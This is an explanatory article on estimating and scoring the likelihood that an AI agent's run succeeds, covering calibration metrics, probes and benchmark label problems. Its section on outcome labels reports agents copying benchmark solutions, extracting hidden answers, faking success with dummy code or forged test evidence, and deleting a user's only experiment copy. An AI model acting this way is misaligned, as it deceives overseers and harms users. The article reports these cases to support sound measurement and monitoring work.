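# Estimating whether an AI agent's run will succeed, from token probabilities, stated confidence, reruns and internal probes

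## What a confidence estimate for an agent run is

A confidence estimate for an agent run is a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the agent's attempt at a task will succeed. An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by repeatedly acting and reading the result. It may search files, run commands, query a database or write to a customer, often for dozens of unsupervised steps. Whoever set the task then has to decide whether to rely on the result, and checking it properly can take as long as doing the work by hand. With a good estimate, a company could accept the likely successes, pass the doubtful cases to a person and stop hopeless attempts early.

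Researchers have long made confidence estimates for single answers to single questions, but work on estimates for agents is recent. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) found almost no work on agents from before 2024 in their core corpus of 120 papers.

### A run, its steps and its label

SWE-bench is a benchmark that tests coding agents on a fixed set of tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that the agent gets a code repository and an issue, which is a written report of a problem in the code, and must produce a patch that resolves it. An agent might start by searching the repository for the error message and opening one of the three files it finds. It edits a function, runs the project's tests, finds one still failing, edits again and submits. The benchmark's checker then applies the patch and runs tests that the agent never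 saw.

A step is one action by the agent and the observation it gets back, such as the search command and the list of three files. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) also include the thought, which is the text in which the model reasons before it acts. A run, which most papers call a trajectory, is one complete attempt from the instruction to the stop. In the collection that Rahman and colleagues studied, runs on SWE-bench tasks average 28 steps, and the longest runs reach 200. One task can have many runs with different outcomes, because a language model usually picks each next word partly at random.

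The outcome label $Y$ is 1 if the run achieved the task according to the benchmark's checker and 0 if it did not. The history $h_t$ after step $t$ consists of the starting state, the first $t$ actions and the first $t$ observations.

### The probability depends on what is known

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, define the target as the probability that an agent built on a given model succeeds at the task, given the information $I$ available when someone asks:

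$$P(Y = 1 \mid I)$$

In the paper's opening example, an engineer wants an agent to fix an error in a login service. Before work begins, a second agent reads the issue and the code and estimates a 72% chance of success. Partway through, a monitoring agent gives 78%. A reviewer of the finished patch gives 92%, and a reviewer told to look for bugs gives 85%. The patch fails. The differences between the estimates are not in themselves a contradiction, since $I$ was different for the first three and the fourth came from a different instruction. A separate problem is that all four were high for a run that failed.

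If $I$ contains only the names of the model and the benchmark, the best estimate is the base rate, which is the share of runs that succeed. For GPT-5.2-Codex on the 100 tasks that Kaddour and colleagues used, the base rate was 35%. Giving 35% as the estimate for every run would be perfectly calibrated, because the estimate matches the observed frequency of success, but it would provide no discrimination, because successful runs would score no higher than failed ones.

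A prospective estimate, made before the first step, can use the task description and perhaps the repository, so it mostly reflects how hard the task is for this model. After step $t$, the estimate can also use $h_t$, which may show that the agent has found the faulty function or has tried the same broken command four times. Lin and colleagues write this running estimate as $\hat{R}(h_t)$ and require it to be right at each checkpoint separately, counting only the runs that last that long. Runs that succeed or fail quickly have ended by step 20, so a 70% estimate at that step covers fewer runs, and a different mix of them, than a 70% estimate at step 2.

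A retrospective estimate is made after the run has ended, when the outcome is already fixed. The probability reflects only the assessor's uncertainty about what it cannot see, such as the results of the hidden tests.

A sound estimate may rise or fall as evidence arrives, but it should not drift in a predictable direction. Anyone who can foresee at step 5 that the estimate will be ten points higher on average at step 10 should raise it at step 5. In practice, more information does not always improve an assessor's estimate. On one task from the web browser qutebrowser, an agent that had only read the code gave a 45% chance of success and named the main risk, an exact setting name that it could not look up. A second agent, shown the finished patch, found the logic sound and gave 82%, but the patch failed. One case proves little, but it illustrates how a plausible-looking result can displace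 a correct worry.

### The next action and the generated text

The chance that an agent's next action is correct differs from the chance that its run will succeed. Opening the file named in the issue is almost certainly right, even on a task the agent will almost certainly fail. Rahman and colleagues had human annotators look for the first mistake in each of 2,518 runs, defining a mistake as a decision that was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time and that led away from any solution. The agent made a mistake but still solved the task in 343 runs, and it failed in another 588 where the annotators found no single decisive mistake. In about 84% of the failed software-engineering and computer-use runs, the last step was correct on its own, so an assessor who looked only at that step would have approved most of those failures. Multiplying the step probabilities together does not give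 the run's chance of success, because steps in the same run tend to go right or wrong together.

The probability of the text an agent writes is also different from the probability that its run succeeds. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and choosing one. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of that exact text, which depends heavily on wording and length. Lin and colleagues give the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", which share one meaning. The model divides its probability among such phrasings, so each can be improbable even when the answer is certain. Longer texts also tend to be less probable. A thousand-token program whose tokens each have a probability of 99% has a probability of about 1 in 23,000, whether or not it works.

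*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) defines the uncertainty of a run from the probabilities of its actions and observations. It separately requires that the average uncertainty be lower for runs with higher reward. Only an experiment can show whether a real agent meets that requirement.

### Four signals

A signal is any measured quantity used to make a confidence estimate. Four kinds are most common in the literature, and they differ in what the user needs in order to use them.

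Token log-probabilities are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens it wrote. They require no extra computation, since the model computes them anyway. Several works treat a run as a series of actions, each with its own list of log-probabilities. One of them, *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026), then joins the lists into one long trace. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) use only the tokens of the action itself, a tool call or a message, and ignore the reasoning before it. Access to the probabilities is an obstacle because, according to Oh and colleagues, most of the leading models do not consistently provide them to users.

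To get a stated confidence, someone asks the model how likely the run is to succeed, and the model writes a number. This requires only text input and output and, in its simplest form, one extra request. Kaddour and colleagues had a separate agent inspect the code before answering, which took an average of 12.7 steps and cost $0.23 per task, or 23.4 steps and $0.52 when the agent was told to look for bugs. Bouchard and Chauhan also test a variant in which the model answers "True" or "False" and the score is the probability of "True", which requires token probabilities.

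Rerun consistency is how much repeated runs of the same task agree in answer, actions or final state. Measuring it doesn't require access to the model's internals, but it does require an environment that can be reset, since an agent that issues refunds would otherwise issue them again on every rerun. It also takes more computation than the other methods. Bouchard and Chauhan compare one main run with three more, so they need four runs to assess one, and Oh and colleagues consider the extra computation prohibitive for long tasks.

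Probes read the model's hidden activations. While a model processes text, each of its layers turns every token into a list of numbers and hands the list to the next layer; those lists are the activations. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) takes the list at one chosen layer, at the last token of the run so far, as the internal state $\mathbf{h}$ of the agent. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) the model has 40 layers and the list holds 2,048 numbers, recorded after the first, third, fifth and tenth turns. A probe is a small classifier trained on such lists to predict the outcome label. The usual kind is linear: it multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1,

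$$\hat{y} = \sigma(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{h} + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Training finds the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$ that give high values to runs with label 1 and low values to runs with label 0. The classifier is deliberately linear, so that it can only pick up information that the activations already hold in a simple form. A more powerful one might compute the answer itself. With 2,048 weights, a linear classifier could still memorise the training runs, so the same study tests its probes on tasks absent from the training data.

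A probe requires the model's weights, so people who use a closed model through an API can't use one. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, saved the text of each run and later passed it through the same open model to recover the activations. Live use doesn't need this extra pass, because the model produces the activations as it writes. Collecting labelled runs to train the probe takes the most effort.

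Labels matter for the other signals too. Rerun agreement and average log-probability become probabilities of success only after recalibration, which fits a map from score to success rate on runs with known outcomes. If three of four reruns agree, for example, the chance of success is not necessarily 75%. Of these signals, only stated confidence is given as a probability, and checking whether it is reliable also takes labelled runs.

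### Where outcome labels come from and how they go wrong

For code, the label usually comes from unit tests, short programs that call the patched code and compare the results with the expected ones. For tasks that change records, a checker inspects the final state. Bouchard and Chauhan use tasks of this kind from $\tau^2$-bench, which involve customer service for a shop, an airline and a telecoms company. The benchmark's checks may cover the final state, the agent's response or certain required actions. Other benchmarks compare a final answer with a reference answer. Where none of these checks is possible, another language model reads the run and judges whether it succeeded.

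Any of these can mark good work as failure. Mammen and colleagues had to remove 19 database tasks because the benchmark's own reference queries were malformed or inconsistent. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) found a larger problem in its audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspect. Investigator agents under human supervision then judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that roughly 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its earlier recommendation of the benchmark. Some tests required implementation details that the task never mentioned, so they rejected working patches. Others covered too little and passed incomplete patches.

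Kaddour and colleagues drew their 100 tasks from this same benchmark, so the audit bears on their finding that agents overrate their own work. As a worst case, suppose 30 of the 100 tasks were broken and a correct patch was recorded as a failure on every one of them. GPT-5.2-Codex would then have succeeded on 65% of tasks instead of 35%, still below the 73% that its reviewers predicted on average. Gemini 3 Pro would rise from 22% to 52%, against a prediction of 77%. Claude Opus 4.5 would rise to 57%, too close to its predicted 61% for a sample of 100 to separate. Incorrectly recorded failures could therefore account for much of the measured gap, but probably not all of it for the first two models.

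The opposite error is labelling a run 1 when the agent did not do the work. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some models copied SWE-bench Pro solutions from the projects' commit histories, the record of past changes to the code. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found the problem on a larger scale with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR was estimating the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. From the same runs, the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if the cheating runs were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR regards none of the three figures as robust.

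Rahman and colleagues audited the safety of runs that had passed and found 65 unsafe actions. None were necessary for the task, and three quarters were irreversible. In one run, the disk was full, so the agent deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. The checker scored the task as solved. They also found agents that faked success by submitting dummy code instead of a solution, fabricating the output of a completed run, or forging evidence that a test had passed. This happened mostly in open-ended scientific tasks, where no automatic checker could detect the fake.

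Between 3 and 14 solved runs contained an irreversible destructive action, depending on which of two model judges read them. The paper's counts imply about 1,150 solved runs, so even the higher figure is little more than 1%. The paper gives no count of faked successes, and the preprint still has placeholders for some analyses. The evidence shows that such runs exist and that a pass mark can conceal them, but their frequency in ordinary use is unknown.

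Using a model to label runs also introduces errors. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in each run, or to report that there was none. On 600 software-engineering runs, of which 306 had failed and 294 were correct, GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of the failed runs. Its precision was 61%, which implies that it also flagged more than half of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.6 missed about two thirds of the failures. Finding the first mistake is harder than judging whether a run passed or failed, so a model asked only for pass or fail may make fewer errors. Still, the two models err in opposite directions, so the labels would depend strongly on which one produced them.

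An estimate can't be more reliable than the label that defines success. If forged test results count as successes in the training data, a probe fitted to that data will give forged runs high scores, and an evaluation on new runs labeled the same way will count those scores as correct. Such a label also ignores any damage the agent does on the way to a passing result. A 95% estimate can therefore be accurate about whether the run will pass the checker without indicating whether the agent deleted something the user needed.

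## Scoring confidence by calibration and discrimination

Once a set of runs has outcome labels, an evaluator can compare the labels with the confidence estimates. An estimate can be calibrated without discriminating, or the reverse, so researchers usually report several scores.

The same ten runs illustrate all of these scores. An estimator gives five of the runs a confidence of 0.9, and three of them succeed. It gives the other five 0.6, and one succeeds. Four of the ten runs succeed, so the base rate is 0.4. In the formulas, $c_i$ is the confidence for run $i$, $Y_i$ is its outcome label and $n$ is the number of runs.

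### Four scores on ten runs

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and success rate. The evaluator sorts the runs into $M$ bins of similar confidence and computes

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

where $B_m$ is the set of runs in bin $m$, $\text{acc}$ is the share of them that succeeded and $\text{conf}$ is their mean confidence. The gap is 0.3 for the runs at 0.9, of which 60% succeeded, and 0.4 for the runs at 0.6, of which 20% succeeded. Each bin holds half of the runs, so the ECE is 0.35.

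The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and label:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (c_i - Y_i)^2$$

A success at 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum, and a failure at 0.9 adds 0.81. A success at 0.6 adds 0.16, and a failure at 0.6 adds 0.36. The ten terms sum to 3.25, so their mean, the Brier score, is 0.325.

Log loss replaces the squared difference with a logarithm:

$$\text{LL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl[\,Y_i \ln c_i + (1-Y_i)\ln(1-c_i)\,\bigr]$$

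The log loss here is 0.910. In practice, it differs from the Brier score mainly when confidence is near 0 or 1. A failed run with a confidence of 0.99 adds 0.98 to the Brier sum and 4.6 to the log-loss sum, and a failed run with a confidence of exactly 1 makes the log loss infinite. Evaluators therefore clip confidences to keep them slightly above 0 and below 1.

The Brier score and log loss are strictly proper: their expected value is best only when the estimator reports the true probability. If a run's true chance of success is 0.6 and the estimate is $p$, the expected Brier score is $(p-0.6)^2 + 0.24$, which is lowest, and so best, at $p = 0.6$.

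AUROC depends only on the order of the runs. It is the chance that a randomly chosen successful run has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting as half. If $n_1$ runs succeed and $n_0$ fail,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i:\,Y_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,Y_j=0}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[c_i > c_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[c_i = c_j]\Bigr)$$

Four successes and six failures form 24 pairs. In 12 of them, a success at 0.9 is paired with a failure at 0.6, and each of these pairs counts 1. Ten pairs are ties, which count 0.5 each. In the other two, a success at 0.6 is paired with a failure at 0.9, and these count 0. The total is 17 out of 24, or about 0.71.

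### What the Brier score combines

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts. Group the runs by confidence, so that group $k$ has $n_k$ runs with the same confidence $c_k$ and a success rate of $\bar y_k$, and let $\bar y$ be the base rate. Then

$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(c_k - \bar y_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(\bar y_k - \bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

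For the ten runs this is $0.125 - 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.325$. The reliability term is the squared calibration gap, so lower is better despite its name. Resolution measures how far the groups' success rates are from the base rate. The uncertainty term depends only on the outcomes, so no estimator can change it.

*Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) presents Siegert's interpretation, in which all three parts come from the Brier scores of the original estimates, a recalibrated version and a constant. Recalibrating replaces each confidence with the success rate of its group, so 0.9 becomes 0.6 and 0.6 becomes 0.2. This lowers the Brier score by 0.125 to 0.20, and the reduction is the reliability term. Giving every run the base rate of 0.4 instead produces a Brier score of 0.24, which is the uncertainty term. The resolution term is the difference between 0.24 and 0.20,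 which is 0.04.

*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) counts a forecast as useful only if its Brier score is lower than its uncertainty term, which requires resolution to exceed reliability error. The original estimates fail this test because their Brier score is 0.325 and the uncertainty term is 0.24, which is also the score from forecasting 40% for all ten runs.

*Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that resolution measures how much success rates vary with the forecast but ignores the direction, so a signal can have high resolution even if it ranks runs backwards. If the estimator gives 0.2 to the better group and 0.6 to the worse one, the resolution is still 0.04, although the AUROC falls to 7/24. The reliability term reflects the error by rising to 0.16.

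Bröcker's *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the three-part split to every strictly proper score, including log loss. The four sets of estimates for the same ten runs compare as follows.

| Confidence for the better and worse group | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.325 | 0.910 | 0.71 |
| Recalibrated: 0.6 and 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.587 | 0.71 |
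| Base rate: 0.4 for all | 0 | 0.24 | 0.673 | 0.50 |
| Swapped: 0.2 and 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.945 | 0.29 |

The constant 0.4 does as well on ECE as the recalibrated estimates, although it can't be used to choose which run to check. The original estimates do as well on AUROC as the recalibrated ones, but a company that accepts every run above 0.8 without review would accept five runs using the original estimates, two of which failed, and none using the recalibrated ones. The Brier score and log loss respond to both calibration and discrimination, but neither shows whether a poor score comes from the probability scale or from the ranking. Lin and colleagues recommend reporting a calibration gap, a proper score and a ranking measure together. When they scored five estimators on the same runs, the three kinds of measure put them in three different orders. An estimator can also get a high AUROC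 pooled over many tasks by giving lower scores to hard tasks, and only within-task AUROC excludes this.

When someone can review only some of the runs, a risk–coverage curve reflects the decision more closely. The evaluator accepts runs in order of decreasing confidence and plots the failure rate among accepted runs (the risk) against the share accepted (the coverage). In the example, accepting the five runs at 0.9 gives 50% coverage at 40% risk, and accepting everything gives 60% risk. The area under the curve (AURC) summarizes the result, and lower is better. Like AUROC, it depends only on the order of the runs, and the two usually agree. Bouchard and Chauhan ranked their signals by AUROC and by the prediction rejection ratio, which also measures how well a signal identifies runs to reject, and found a median rank correlation of 0.95. The curve doesn't account for the consequences of stopping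 a run partway, when the agent may already have done half of the work or something it cannot undo.

### Recalibration repairs the scale and leaves the order

Platt scaling, a common method of recalibration, is a logistic regression with one input. Applied to a confidence $c$, it usually works on the log-odds, $\text{logit}(c) = \ln\frac{c}{1-c}$:

$$c' = \sigma\bigl(a + b\,\text{logit}(c)\bigr)$$

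where $\sigma$ turns log-odds back into a probability. On the ten runs, the best fit is $b = 1$ and $a = -\ln 6$, which divides the odds by six. Odds of 9 to 1 become 1.5 to 1, so 0.9 turns into 0.6. Odds of 1.5 to 1 become 1 to 4, so 0.6 turns into 0.2.

Temperature scaling has a single parameter $T$ and divides the log-odds by it:

$$c' = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{logit}(c)}{T}\right)$$

A $T$ above 1 pulls every estimate towards 0.5 but never past it. No temperature can turn 0.6 into 0.2, and the best fit for the ten runs, with $T$ at about 13, gives 0.54 and 0.51. Temperature scaling suits estimates that are too extreme at both ends. When an agent is overconfident about nearly everything and usually fails, the estimates need the downward shift that $a$ provides. Isotonic regression is more flexible because it can fit any non-decreasing step function, but it needs more labelled runs.

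Platt scaling with a positive $b$ and temperature scaling both preserve the order of any two runs. AUROC depends only on that order, so it stays the same. In the example, two failures at 0.9 rank above a success at 0.6. No increasing map can reverse that order, so correcting it requires new information about the runs. Isotonic regression can merge neighbouring values into ties, which may shift AUROC slightly, but it cannot separate runs that had the same score.

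Recalibration can greatly improve calibration while barely changing discrimination. In *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026) had Gemma 4 31B state its chance of success at every step of 201 customer-service runs from $\tau^2$-bench, of which 44% succeeded. Most of the stated values were close to 0.90, 0.95 or 1.00. To avoid testing a map on the runs used to fit it, they split the runs into halves, fitted Platt scaling on each half and applied it to the other. The three common values became 0.33, 0.34 and 0.47. ECE fell from 0.54 to 0.08, while AUROC moved only from 0.62 to 0.61. The small change in AUROC arose because the two halves had slightly different maps.

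After recalibration, the log loss averaged over steps fell from 6.35 to 0.68. Much of that drop depends on the clipping rule. When confidences are clipped one millionth short of certainty, a failed run given a confidence of 1.00 has a log loss of 13.8, and clipping at one thousandth would halve it. The Brier score, which doesn't depend on clipping in this way, fell from 0.54 to 0.24. Stating the base rate at every step would have scored 0.25, so the recalibrated estimates were hardly more useful than a constant.

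### How far to trust a measured ECE

With few runs, ECE is too high on average, because success rates in small bins scatter even when the estimates are perfect. *V-ECE* (2026) explains that ECE uses the absolute distance between the confidence and a noisy success rate, so deviations above and below don't cancel. If the recalibrated estimates of 0.6 and 0.2 were exactly right, new samples of ten runs, five at each value, would still have an average ECE of about 0.15. With a hundred runs, the average would be about 0.05.

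*The Confidence Trap* (2026) measured how sample size affects expected calibration error (ECE) by drawing random subsets from 771 sentences that test language models for gender bias. The mean ECE was 0.263 with 50 sentences and 0.240 with 500. The standard deviation between subsets fell more, from 0.038 to 0.008, but the second figure understates how much independent samples would vary because the larger subsets overlapped heavily.

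The choice of bins also matters, because wide bins let opposite errors cancel. The swapped estimates from the table have an ECE of 0.40 with one bin per value. With a single bin, the ECE is 0, because their mean confidence and success rate are both 0.4. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves that, apart from sampling noise, binning can only lower the apparent calibration error. More bins reduce the cancellation but leave fewer runs in each, which adds noise. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), the statistical bias becomes negligible only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of runs. One proposal it cites makes the number of bins proportional to the cube root of the number of runs, so doubling the bins requires eight times as many runs.

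The ECE of stated confidence is especially sensitive to bin edges, because models tend to repeat a few round numbers. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), GPT-5.2's ECE on a multiple-choice exam benchmark differed by up to about 13% in relative terms between 10 and 20 bins. Some evaluators give each bin the same number of runs instead of the same width. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) keeps adding bins as long as the success rate rises from each bin to the next. None of these rules is correct in general, so a ranking of methods by ECE is credible only if it stays the same when the bins change.

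Wrong labels also limit how precisely calibration can be measured. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, a language model judged whether runs had succeeded, and it agreed with human experts on 90–95% of a checked subset. Label errors at that rate could shift a bin's success rate by several percentage points, so a difference of 0.02 in ECE between two methods in that paper is weak evidence that one is better calibrated.

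Confidence intervals show part of this noise. The usual method is the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the data with replacement, recomputes the score on each and reports the range that holds 95% of the results. For agents, the evaluator must decide whether to draw steps, runs or tasks. Ten runs with 50 steps each give 500 pairs of confidence and label but only ten outcomes, because every step of a run has the same label. If the confidence hardly changes within a run, drawing steps as if they were independent makes the interval about seven times too narrow. Lin and colleagues therefore draw whole runs. Their first experiment averaged only 3.2 steps per run, so the difference was small (±0.032 with whole runs, ±0.027 with single steps). When the same task has several runs, the tasks are the independent units, and Bouchard and Chauhan draw tasks.

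If the method includes recalibration, the evaluator should also refit the map on every new sample. In the same experiment, the interval for one recalibrated estimator's calibration error was 0.018 to 0.076 without refitting and 0.017 to 0.133 with it. Without refitting, the evaluator treats the fitted map as if it were known exactly, which makes recalibration look more dependable than it is.

### Scoring estimates made repeatedly during a run

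A live monitor's estimate $\hat R(h_t)$ is calibrated at checkpoint $t$, a point at which the evaluator reads it, if

$$P\bigl(Y = 1 \mid \hat R(h_t) = r\bigr) = r$$

for every value $r$ that it takes, among the runs that reach $t$.

Lin and colleagues propose a score for such estimates, the Trajectory-Checkpoint Expected Calibration Error (TC-ECE). It applies the ECE formula to all pairs of estimate and final outcome from all checkpoints together. If $I_m$ is the set of pairs (run $j$, checkpoint $t$) whose estimates fall in bin $m$, and $n_{\text{ck}}$ is the total number of pairs,

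$$\text{TC-ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|I_m|}{n_{\text{ck}}}\left|\,\frac{1}{|I_m|}\sum_{(j,t)\in I_m} Y^{(j)} - \frac{1}{|I_m|}\sum_{(j,t)\in I_m} \hat R\bigl(h_t^{(j)}\bigr)\right|$$

Lin and colleagues stress that a low pooled score is a weaker guarantee than calibration at each checkpoint, because errors at different checkpoints can cancel. In the earlier example of ten runs with four successes, the successful runs might all finish before step 20 while the six failing runs continue past it. If a monitor gives every run a 25% chance of success at both step 1 and step 20, its estimate is 15 points too low at step 1, where 40% of the runs will succeed, and 25 points too high at step 20, where none of the remaining runs will. Pooling the two checkpoints gives 16 pairs of estimate and outcome, four of them successes. The pooled success rate is therefore 25%, which matches the monitor's estimate,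 so the TC-ECE is 0 even though the monitor is miscalibrated at both checkpoints.

Easy runs often finish early, so the runs still going at step 20 are harder on average than those at step 1. A typical run at step 20 can therefore have a chance of success far below the base rate at the start, even if nothing new has gone wrong, and a monitor has to lower its estimate just because the run is still going.

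To detect such errors, the evaluator can compute ECE separately for each step or band of steps and report the average, the maximum and the number of runs behind each value. In the example, the two values are 0.15 and 0.25. On real data the maximum can be inflated, because late groups are small and ECE tends to be higher in small groups. Lin and colleagues simulated a perfectly calibrated monitor with the same pattern of checkpoints as their first experiment. Its worst group typically had 2.2 times the pooled error, and ratios between 1.1 and 5.0 were also ordinary. They also recommend the signed gap, the mean estimate at a step minus the success rate among the runs that reach it. In the example, it is −0.15 at step 1 and +0.25 at step 20. The signed gap shows the direction of the error and requires far fewer runs than a binned score.

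The monitor can also distort the sample. If it stops runs that it rates as very unlikely to succeed, later checkpoints contain only the runs it let continue. An evaluator should turn off this stopping during testing or correct for the selection.

### A proper score for the whole sequence

*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reduces a sequence of confidences to one number (the last value, the average or the minimum), then computes ECE and the Brier score on it. Raghu and colleagues show that this reduction can favour dishonest reporting. Suppose the average is scored, and the true chance of success is 0.5 at step 1 and either 0.7 or 0.3 at step 2. Honest reports average 0.6 or 0.4. An estimator that exaggerates at step 2, reporting 0.9 or 0.1, averages 0.7 or 0.3, which matches the final probabilities and earns a better Brier score. Scoring only the last value doesn't penalise honesty,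 but it ignores the earlier estimates.

Their alternative, the Trajectory Proper Score (TPS), scores every step and adds up the results:

$$\text{TPS} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\, S(F_t, Y)$$

Here $F_t$ is the reported probability at step $t$, $T$ is the number of steps, and $S$ is any strictly proper score with its sign chosen so that higher is better, such as the negative of the log loss for one estimate. The weights $w_t$ are positive and sum to 1. By default they fall linearly from the first step to the last, because early errors can influence more of what follows. The expected TPS is highest only when every $F_t$ equals the true probability given the history up to that step. Any departure from the true probability lowers the expected score at that step, and because every weight is positive, it also lowers the expected TPS.

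The proof requires weights fixed in advance, but runs differ in length. In the experiments, Raghu and colleagues set the weights for each run according to its final length, which is unknown during the run and often correlates with the outcome. Suppose half of the runs succeed after three steps, the other half fail after nine, and they look identical at step 1. The default weight of that step is 0.5 in the short runs and 0.2 in the long ones. The confidence that gets the best expected score at step 1 is then about 0.71, although the true probability of success is 0.5. A plain average of Brier scores over all checkpoints, which Lin and colleagues suggest reporting beside TC-ECE, avoids this problem, but long runs then dominate the result.

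Some runs reach a step limit before any outcome exists. Raghu and colleagues tested 500 runs on WebShop, a simulated online store with a 30-step limit. Only 163 runs finished, 145 hit the limit and 192 stopped because the agent produced output that the software could not read. Scoring only the finished runs leaves out the long and probably harder ones. An exact version of TPS for unfinished runs weights the two possible outcomes by the chance that the run would have succeeded if it had continued. An evaluator could estimate that chance by restarting the run many times from where it stopped. The simple version used on WebShop sets the chance to zero. Adding the 145 runs that hit the limit raised the score of the recalibrated stated confidence from −0.816 to −0.657, where 0 would be perfect. The score rose because the simple version treats every added run as a failure and the estimates were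 already fairly low, not because the estimates had improved. If the step limit is part of the task, those runs did fail and no outcome is missing, so an evaluator has to decide what counts as success before choosing the score.

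## Telling hard tasks apart from failing runs

Because pooled AUROC compares runs of different tasks, an estimator can do well on it just by ranking the tasks from easy to hard.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (EsfandyariDoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, October 2026) illustrates this with two SWE-bench tasks from Django, a web framework. One agent attempted each task ten times, solving django-10914 nine times and django-10973 once. Suppose an estimator gives every run its task's success rate, which is 0.9 for django-10914 and 0.1 for django-10973.

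The ten successes and ten failures form 100 pairs. In 81 of them, the success is on the easy task and the failure is on the hard one, so the estimator ranks the pair correctly. Another 18 pairs are ties between runs of the same task, which count half. The last pair is the success on the hard task and the failure on the easy one, which the estimator ranks incorrectly. The total is 90 out of 100, a pooled AUROC of 0.90. Within either task, all runs have the same confidence, so the AUROC is 0.50. The estimates are perfectly calibrated and would help a company decide which task to give to a person, but they would not help anyone watching an attempt at django-10973 predict whether that attempt will succeed.

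### Within-task AUROC and its share of the pooled figure

EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues therefore compare successes and failures within a unit, meaning one model's attempts at one task. If unit $u$ has $s_u$ successful runs and $f_u$ failed ones, they form $m_u = s_u f_u$ pairs. With $A_u$ for the AUROC inside the unit and $M$ for the number of such pairs in all units together,

$$A_{\text{within}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_u m_u\,A_u$$

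Each unit counts in proportion to its number of pairs. A unit with five successes and five failures has 25 pairs, and one with nine successes and one failure has 9. A unit whose runs all had the same outcome has no pairs, so it doesn't count. Some other papers weight all tasks equally, but doing so hardly changed the study's early results.

Pooled AUROC is a weighted average of the comparisons within units and those between them:

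$$A_{\text{pool}} = w\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{cross}}, \qquad w = \frac{\sum_u s_u f_u}{\bigl(\sum_u s_u\bigr)\bigl(\sum_u f_u\bigr)}$$

In the Django example, $w$ is 0.18 and $A_{\text{cross}}$ is 81/82, or about 0.99. The weight shrinks as a benchmark grows, because the number of same-task pairs grows in proportion to the number of tasks, while the total number of pairs grows with the square of the number of tasks. With 500 tasks, half of them like django-10914 and half like django-10973, $w$ would be 0.0007. The real collections in the study have weights this small or smaller.

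| Collection of runs | Runs | Tasks | Models | Units with both outcomes | $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent (coding) | 80,036 | 3,591 | 3 | 926 | 0.025% |
| SWE-rebench (coding) | 67,074 | 6,306 | 1 | 1,741 | 0.0034% |
| LiveClawBench (ten domains) | 6,834 | 134 | 17 | 500 | 0.0088% |
| Laguna-XS.2 on SWE-bench | 5,000 | 500 | 1 | 203 | 0.068% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on SWE-bench | 5,000 | 500 | 1 | 174 | at most 0.068% |

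Within-task comparisons have a weight of 0.068% in the pooled AUROC, so raising within-task AUROC from 0.5 to 1 would add only 0.0003 to the pooled figure if the comparisons between tasks stayed the same. But a monitor that detected failing runs would also rank more pairs from different tasks correctly, so its pooled AUROC would rise further. We cannot tell from the pooled figure alone whether a monitor detected failing runs or hard tasks.

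Many benchmarks record only one attempt per task, so $w$ is 0 and within-task AUROC is undefined, as Bulut (2026) points out in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*. The evaluator can then only check whether the signal improves on a baseline that uses the task description alone.

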